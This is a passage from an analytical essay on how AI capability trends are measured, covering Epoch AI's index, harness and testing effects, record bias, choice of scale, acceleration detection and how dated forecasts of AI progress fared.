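Epoch AI limits both problems by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. But it keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including those outside that range.

### Scores from different testers

Epoch AI ran only five of the paper's benchmarks itself. The other scores came from benchmark makers, AI companies and others, who often used different harnesses for different models. The formula has no term for the harness, so a model tested with a more generous harness looks more capable. On WeirdML, for example, a harness that raised a model's score from 49% to 59% would raise the ability implied by that score by about five points, equivalent to four months of progress at the recent pace.

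If harnesses varied only at random, most of these errors would cancel out over many benchmarks. But the trend would be wrong if newer models regularly got better harnesses than older ones, which is plausible because testers of newer models have more experience and often larger budgets. Ho and colleagues excluded agents built for a single benchmark, but when a model had several scores from different settings, they used the highest. They didn't estimate how much of the annual gain came from testing conditions.

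Companies may also publish only their best results or train for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the effect of selective reporting because they include unfavorable results too. It concedes that training for benchmarks can make some models look more capable than they are.

Ho and colleagues checked for both effects by estimating abilities separately from two sets of recent benchmarks. At least one major AI company had published a score on each of the nine benchmarks in the first set, and none had on the ten in the second. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, or two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences this large fairly often (the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37). With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. It also wouldn't detect companies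 training for the general style of benchmark questions, since that would raise scores on both sets.

### Which benchmarks and which curve

Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks to see how much the trend depended on which ones were included. The median gain was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a benchmark other than WinoGrande to set the scale also made little difference.

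So the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But random subsets have roughly the same mixture of subjects as the full collection, which the researchers say is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. If the collection contains too few tests of everyday office work, so will nearly every subset.

The choice of years had a larger effect. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards, and adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the gain to 0.42 units a year (interval 0.37 to 0.46). In that version, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, although to many users the first step seemed larger. The researchers suggest that people noticed the second step less because more models came out in between, or that the early estimates are unreliable.

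The shape of the curve is another assumption. On an S-shaped curve, raising a score from 90% to 99% takes nearly seven times as much extra ability as raising it from 50% to 59%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, on which both gains take the same amount. It fitted the data about as well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the S-shaped curve.

The scores therefore give little reason to prefer one curve over the other. This weakens the claim that the index's units are equal throughout, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 is, as Epoch AI puts it, in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The overlap between benchmarks reduces this problem, because a model near the top of one is often near the middle of another, where the two curves are similar. A long rise such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would appear with either curve, but a modest change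 in its pace might not.

### Past scores that change

Each new result can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the ability of every model that took it. A model's index can therefore change even if nobody has tested it again:

| Model | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 122 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 |

The later figure for GPT-4 comes from Globaia, a website that presents Epoch AI's data, and the earlier figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from an older Epoch AI analysis. GPT-4's drop is well within its original interval of more than nine points. GPT-6 Astra's score rose three points in under two months, during which Epoch AI switched to the Bayesian method and probably added new results for the model. Three points equal about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace.

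Epoch AI says its scores may shift slightly because it estimates everything together. It limits this movement by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but models far from these two can still move a long way. If new results reduced the estimated gap between the two fixed models by 10%, every other distance on the scale would grow by about 11%, and a model at 174 would move to nearly 177 even though its own results hadn't changed.

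Refitting usually improves the estimates, but a trend should use scores from a single day, as with Arena's ratings. Comparing GPT-4's old score of 126 with Claude Fable 5.2's 174 gives a gain of 48 points, while the two current scores differ by 52.

### Giving less weight to near-duplicates

If developers publish ten similar mathematics benchmarks, an index that counts every benchmark equally will become mostly a measure of mathematics. Lin and Lin designed Balance of Benchmarks to prevent this. Like Ho and colleagues, they fit a curve for each benchmark and estimate one ability per model. They also use a language model to turn each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together, and give less weight to benchmarks in crowded areas:

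$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})}, \qquad k(d) = e^{-d^2/(2h^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the descriptions of benchmarks $i$ and $j$, and $h$ sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical descriptions and approaches 0 for unrelated ones. A benchmark with no close neighbours has a weight of 1. Three identical copies each have a weight of one third, so together they count as one benchmark. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 each have a weight of two thirds, for a total of 1.33.

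Lin and Lin tested the method on 5,371 developer-reported scores covering 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations (models with particular settings). For each of eight benchmarks, they added four copies and measured how far models moved in the rankings. Models moved an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new weights.

The weights could make things worse when models had results for different benchmarks in a group. Suppose two near-identical benchmarks each have a weight of one half. For a model with both results, their total weight is one, as intended. For a model with only one of them, it is one half, so the model's other results count for too much. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has results for.

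The new weights did not clearly change how well the method predicted rankings on benchmarks that Lin and Lin had held back. But using the full collection of benchmarks instead of ten selected ones raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from about 0.80 to 0.84, with or without the new weights. This supports Epoch AI's practice of keeping old, saturated benchmarks, which can still separate weaker models.

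For a history of progress, the method mainly helps when the skills that new benchmarks test change over time. If most new benchmarks test programming, a trend that weights all benchmarks equally will increasingly reflect programming, and this method reduces that effect. But benchmarks with similar descriptions aren't always redundant, since a second programming benchmark with fresh questions provides new evidence. Lin and Lin also rescale abilities to a standard average and spread at each update, and they report rankings rather than an annual gain. Their results therefore don't show whether Ho and colleagues' 0.55 units a year is too high or too low.

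### Rating questions on several dimensions

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, replaces the single ability with a profile of abilities. To build it, Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had a language model rate how much each question demanded on 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. They checked a sample of the model's ratings against human ratings. Ratings start at 0, which means the question doesn't require that ability. For most kinds of knowledge, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond.

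To score a model on one dimension, Zhou and colleagues use the questions on which no other dimension has a higher demand level. They fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of that dimension, and the score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. A model that scores 4 in natural science should therefore correctly answer about half of the questions that demand level 4 in natural science and no higher level in any other dimension.

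This method links benchmarks through difficulty ratings made outside the leaderboard. The ratings don't depend on which models take the test, so adding a new model leaves older models' scores unchanged. Each score also corresponds to a description of what a model can do, unlike an index value such as 174. However, if a language model misjudges what makes a question hard for other language models, adding more results won't correct the rating, whereas Epoch AI's method estimates difficulty from the results themselves.

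The profiles of 21 models suggest that progress has been broad. The best score on nearly every dimension has risen in roughly a straight line, with no sign of a plateau. The volume dimension rises with the logarithm of the time a person would need for a task, so its steady growth agrees with METR's finding that time horizons grow exponentially. The profiles also show differences that a single index would hide. Knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length before answering gain more in logic and in understanding other people's thoughts.

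These trends cover fewer models and narrower conditions than Epoch AI's. The 21 models include none from Anthropic, and they answered in text without tools. The method also unfairly scores models with uneven abilities. Suppose a question requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in biology, and a model that is excellent at mathematics fails it because it lacks the biology knowledge. The failure lowers the model's mathematics score but doesn't affect its biology score.

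The first version of ADeLe has no questions above level 5, and the best models have passed that level on every dimension, so their scores are extrapolated from questions that are mostly too easy for them. Zhou and colleagues could add harder questions without re-running the old models, but only if raters assign the higher levels in a way that is consistent with the existing ones.

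## From scores to a trend: which models count, under what conditions, on what scale

Even when every score is on one scale, someone has to choose which models to include in the trend. In Epoch AI's data from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, has an index of 161.7. GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model that OpenAI released twelve days later, has 143.6. That gap is more than a year of progress at the best models' recent pace. A trend line through all releases would therefore depend on how many small models companies happened to publish.

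Most analysts follow the record instead, counting a model only if it beat every earlier one. The record can still hide what individual companies are doing. This table, calculated from Epoch AI's data, gives the best index score that each company had reached by the end of June:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gain in first year | Gain in second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any company | 130.0 | 147.5 | 162.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
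| OpenAI | 128.8 | 147.5 | 161.7 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Anthropic | 130.0 | 143.0 | 162.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 127.2 | 145.8 | 154.6 | 18.7 | 8.8 |

Progress slowed at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sped up at Anthropic, while growth in the overall record slowed slightly. The overall slowdown is well within the scores' margins of error. Anthropic's speedup is harder to dismiss as noise because it is about twice its standard error.

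In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's well-known speed-up in 2024 was really OpenAI's. OpenAI then held the record for so long that its own trend and the industry's were almost the same. Anthropic's trend shows no such break in 2024. Its slope roughly doubled in late 2025, a change about as large as OpenAI's. The record never sped up twice, because the two companies sped up at different times and took turns holding it.

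Release schedules also affect the trend. If a company splits one large improvement into five small releases, a chart with one dot per record has five dots instead of one, and a line fitted to the dots gives that period more weight. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data for its April 2026 report on acceleration in four ways. It used only record-setting models, then only the main numbered releases from three companies, then the best score available on each day, and then a daily series that rises smoothly from one record to the next. The main conclusions were the same each time.

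### Records are partly luck

A record also tends to be too high, because a model is more likely to set one when its measurement error is in its favour. Suppose a company releases twelve models of exactly the same ability, 150, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The expected record rises anyway:

| Models tested so far | Expected record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150.0 |
| 3 | 151.7 |
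| 6 | 152.5 |
| 12 | 153.3 |

A chart of these records would show about three points of progress, or roughly twelve weeks at the recent pace, when there was none.

Real progress limits the problem, since better models soon overtake a lucky score. In Epoch AI's summer data, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all scored between 161.1 and 162.5, with standard errors of about 1.8 points. If all four were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 1.9 points too high on average. The true figure is probably smaller, because the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks. If Epoch AI has overestimated a benchmark's difficulty, all four scores rise together, which doesn't favor any one model.

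If every record is too high by the same amount, the slope of the trend is still right. The slope becomes too steep if the number of models competing closely for first place grows over time. Going from two equal contenders to ten would raise the expected record by another 1.8 points. Spread over three years, that is 0.6 points a year, which is small compared with a trend of 14 points a year. The effect would matter more on a 100-question test, where the standard error is nearly 5 points, or on Arena, where companies have been able to choose which of their private scores became public.

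Testers can remove most of this bias by retesting each record-holder on fresh questions and plotting only the second score. It also helps to report the chance that the top-scoring model really is the best, as Epoch AI now does.

### Models and systems

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other harness it was tested on. The newer model therefore gained 7.6 points on the standard harness. Comparing the older model's standard score with the newer model's adapted score would show a gain of about 37 points, while comparing the older model's 99.9% with the newer model's standard score would show a loss of about 30.

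Running every model in the same harness measures progress in models, while using the best combination of model and harness at each date measures progress in systems, which is closer to what a well-equipped user can achieve. Both trends are legitimate, but a chart that switches between the two methods doesn't measure progress in either models or systems.

Even a standard harness can be hard to keep fixed. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which explains METR's method, notes that METR used the same agent software for most models but modified it slightly for o1-preview and o1. These were among the first reasoning models, released just when the trend seems to have become steeper. The modification may not have affected the slope, or may only have let the new models work properly, but its timing makes it hard to be sure.

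Test conditions can change the measured rate of progress as well as the scores themselves. According to Bastani and colleagues, the best models' scores on ForecastBench's market questions improved by 0.036 Brier points a year on the baseline board, where models don't see the market's price, but by less than half as much, 0.015, on the tournament board, where they do. A model that copies the price already does fairly well, so later models have less room to improve.

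Metaculus has estimated how many months of model progress a good harness is equivalent to. In its autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate harnesses each beat the simple bot on the same model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. New models were raising the simple bots' scores by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, an 8-point gain from a harness equals about nine months of model progress, and the full range is about 6 to 12 months.

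This estimate is probably too high for a typical good harness, because the five bots were the winners and some of their lead was luck. The value of a harness also changes over time. In the first four tournaments, the choice of model made the biggest difference to a bot's score. Harnesses began to explain differences between bots' scores only after most teams had switched to the best models. By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 surveyed bot makers had done so.

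If harnesses improve for a year and then stop, systems will progress faster than models alone during that year, then keep a fixed lead as both progress at the same pace. A trend in system scores measured during that year would overstate the long-run pace.

### Effort and cost

A model can also score higher by using more computing power per answer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that do this and cost more. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. By the following April, GPT-5.5 had reached 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7. Measured from GPT-5, progress was 12 points a year to GPT-5.5 and 16.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Pro models set several of the records in that period, so the official trend partly reflects extra computing power per answer.

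Analysts can separate the two by comparing scores at a fixed cost, or by tracking the cost of a fixed score. Roodman (2026) took the second approach in *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. He found that the cost of a given performance level has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that cost $1,300 would cost about $100 a year later.

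Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation for the computing power used to train models. They first estimated how much ability rises with training compute within a single model family, where the method and data are the same. They could do this for three generations of Meta's Llama models. Any further rise in ability over time must come from better methods or data. Their central estimate is that ability rises by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 for the record.

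By that measure, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. But the estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used to set the relationship, and plausible values range from no fall to a 50-fold fall. The evidence that better methods have contributed to progress is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of their share.

### One series on three scales

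The same results can look like slowing, steady or accelerating progress, depending on the vertical axis. Suppose a model family gains exactly one logit a year on a test whose questions are all equally hard. Suppose also that on a second test, each doubling in the length of a task adds less difficulty than the previous doubling:

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Logits | Gain in logits | Longest task at 50% success | Doublings |
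|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 0 | – | 1 hour | – |
| 2 | 73% | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 15 | 2 | 1 | 8 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 95% | 7 | 3 | 1 | 64 hours | 3 |

Progress is slowing when measured in percentage points, steady in logits, and speeding up in doublings of task length, and all three descriptions are correct.

Something similar happened with METR's results in 2025. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives the share of METR's tasks that three models solved. Their release dates are about 16 weeks apart, and these are the time horizons METR published for them at the time:

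| Model | Released | Score on METR's tasks | Logits | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66% | 0.66 | 1 h 34 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 70% | 0.85 | 2 h 18 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 75% | 1.10 | 4 h 49 min |

The second step was 25% larger than the first in percentage points, almost 40% larger in logits and nearly twice as large in doublings of the time horizon. The commenter suggested that a chart of the raw scores would have pleased sceptics, because a year of heavy investment seemed to have added only about ten points.

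A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, explained that the trend is exponential because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. A steady rise in score therefore corresponds to steady doublings in task length. The post's author showed this by recovering nearly the same trend from the overall scores, without knowing which tasks each model had solved.

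The time horizon is still meaningful, because models have been found to struggle more with tasks that take people longer. But "exponential" describes the horizon in hours, so it would be wrong to conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 was generally twice as capable as GPT-5. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### What survives a change of scale

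Changing the scale stretches some parts of the axis and squeezes others, but it never reverses the order of two scores. It therefore doesn't affect conclusions that depend only on order, such as which model scored highest, when a model first passed a given level, and how many months one group trails another. Roodman's finding that prices fell also holds, because each comparison is between two ways of reaching the same score.

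Researchers can also compare how long two companies took to cover the same range of scores. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI went from 142.7 to 155.1 in just under a year, between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Anthropic went from 143.0 to 155.0 in eight and a half months, between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison doesn't depend on how the scale is stretched, but measurement error can change it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 three months before Opus 4, less than a point below o1. Counting from that model, Anthropic took more than eleven months, and most of the difference between the companies disappears.

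Gradual acceleration does not survive, since a curve that bends slowly upwards on one scale can be straight on another. A sudden bend is more robust. If $C$ is ability on one scale and $f(C)$ is the same ability on another, the speed of progress on the new scale is:

$$\frac{d f(C)}{dt} = f'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

Ability is almost the same immediately before and after a bend, so a smooth change of scale multiplies the speeds of progress before and after it by essentially the same factor, $f'(C)$, and preserves their ratio. If progress suddenly doubles in speed on one scale, it does so on every smooth scale. In practice, analysts need many months of data on each side to measure the two speeds, and the choice of scale matters more as they use data further from the bend.

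### Detecting an acceleration

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect progress speeding up. Their basic set-up had 600 models over ten years, with ability rising steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast. It also included 30 benchmarks, which got harder at a constant rate. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores close to 0 or 100%.

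They then estimated the abilities from the scores alone and fitted two straight lines to the best models, letting the software choose where the lines met. They recorded an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise and all the models speeding up, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. An eightfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

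The method often raises false alarms. When the researchers simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has really doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling. An alarm would then raise that chance to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method together with other evidence to decide what to investigate.

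The simulation was also an easier test than real data would be, because the invented scores followed the S-shaped curve that the method assumes and did not include the effects of leaked questions or improving harnesses. If testers started to use better harnesses in 2027, the improvement would appear in the method's results as an acceleration in the models.

On the real data up to late 2025, the software placed the bend in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below the researchers' threshold of 2, but an estimate that close is no real evidence against a doubling. Adding the sparser results from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the bend to mid-2024.

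Epoch AI's April 2026 report used a stricter test, based on how well a curve predicts scores that weren't used to fit it. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They measured how well each curve predicted the next six months of scores, then added one more result to the fitted data and repeated the test.

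Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted the three series that had sped up (the general index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index). Reasoning models had a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves that bend upwards predicted each series almost as well, so the report established that progress had sped up but not how fast it is now growing.

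The three series overlap in what they test, so they support one another less than three unrelated measures would. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more training by trial and error and more computing power per answer, and the results can't show which mattered most.

### Has progress sped up again?

The more recent argument concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main result. Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.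 ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Epoch AI's public scores are roughly consistent with a speed-up. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year. From then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. But the ratio depends heavily on the last model. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the ratio is 1.3.

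nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts the explanation. The break looks much like OpenAI's in 2024, which nobody attributed to AI doing research, because the agents of that time weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale training of reasoning models later. The two explanations lead to different expectations. If AI is speeding up research, better models should speed it up further and the trend should keep bending upwards. If a new training method caused a single change of slope, the trend should now be straight.

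We can't yet tell the two apart from a leaderboard, since both fit the scores so far. METR also saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Claude Fable 5.2's record in November fits a continuing acceleration, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one result.

### Dated forecasts and what happened

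A trend becomes testable when someone extends it to a date. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted straight lines to ForecastBench's scores to predict when language models would match superforecasters. They presented the result as a way to settle a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who had expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. Metaculus made a similar projection in spring 2026 for its own simple bots:

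| Forecast | Central date | 95% interval | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| ForecastBench, market questions | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | One system ranked above them in July 2026 |
| ForecastBench, all questions | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | The institute judged parity likely in July 2026 |
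| Metaculus, simple bots against professionals | June 2027 | none given | Not yet due |

If the Forecasting Research Institute's disputed judgement is right, the overall forecast was about four months too late, and Cowen was much closer than Silver. All three outcomes fell within the intervals, but this is a modest success because the intervals were 17 to 45 months wide.

The October forecast was also based on different systems from those that reached parity in July. The institute ran the models in the trend itself, with simple prompts and no access to news. The systems that reached parity came from outside teams and could search the web, combine several models and use other tools. Cassi AI's, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, retrieves recent information and combines several models' forecasts. Bastani and colleagues had warned that such systems would probably do better than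 the models in their sample. If a good harness improves forecasts by as much as about nine months of model progress, as in Metaculus's tournaments, then models with simple prompts may still have been short of parity in July.

Metaculus's projection is a trend in models, since its simple bots all use nearly the same method. Subtracting nine months from June 2027 gives September 2026 for the best systems. That agrees fairly well with the summer 2026 tournament, in which the professionals' lead over the best bots was too small to be significant. This check is rough because Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of bots in its tournaments but with single models in its projection.

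Extending the trend in Epoch AI's index forecast too little progress. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that ability would keep rising at the rate they had estimated. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives a record of about 166 on the index in November 2026, or 170 at the top of their interval. The actual record was 174. They had already found that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because it did not account for the effect of reasoning models.

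A forum post from early 2026, also called *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth in time horizons would instead slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a large share of companies' computing budgets. It argued that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year because companies were rapidly expanding this kind of training. Epoch AI's index has not shown a slowdown so far, but the forecast period has another year left.

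*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compares recent progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions from the same organisation, the AI Futures Project. Using METR's estimates, it calculates that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. All the authors now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, the author with the shortest timeline had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Much of the revision depends on one estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3, and most of the key evidence for that estimate is secret.

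### From an index to hours of work

Forecasts become more fragile when they convert one scale into another. Ho and colleagues converted their projection for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from under 3 weeks to 30 weeks. Because the conversion is exponential, small errors in it can change the result substantially. Three years of progress at 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 440. If each unit of ability adds 10% less to the logarithm of the horizon than the formula assumes, the multiplier is about 240.

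Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons that others had extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the pace METR measured in its revised suite.

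Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI handles messy real work. That is plausible, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. But the companies measure success on different tasks and in different ways, which may explain part of the gap. A constant gap would not affect the trend, so it matters more that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did, although four months is a short time to judge a slope.

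### Errors the intervals leave out

The interval around an extrapolated date usually reflects how far the scores scatter around the fitted line, so it can include dates that have already passed without the predicted event. For example, ForecastBench's interval for market questions began in March 2025, seven months before the forecast was made, although the institute already knew that superforecasters were still ahead.

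The choice of scale adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. On ForecastBench, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a Brier score of 0.131, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) had 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. A straight line through the two models' Brier scores reaches the superforecasters' score in June 2026. The date moves to August on the Brier Index, which uses the square root of the Brier score, and to October on a logarithmic scale. These dates are close together because the remaining gap was small, but extending the lines for ten years would produce very different answers.

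An error in the link between rounds is harder to see, because it can move the whole line without scattering the points. In October 2025 GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020, and the best models were improving by 0.016 a year, so closing the gap would take 1.25 years. Suppose the intermediate models go out of date and add 0.005 a year to the apparent improvement. Real progress would be 0.011 a year, and closing the gap would take 1.8 years, nearly seven months longer. The published interval would be no wider, because the points would lie just as close to the line.

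A single error in placing the human forecasters has a similar effect. If the adjustment for difficulty makes the superforecasters look 0.005 worse than they were, the true gap is 0.025, and parity comes almost four months later than the line predicts. More scores from new models make the slope more precise but don't reduce this error. To account for it, the institute would have to estimate how wrong the link could be, as PISA does, and add that uncertainty to the scatter before calculating a date.
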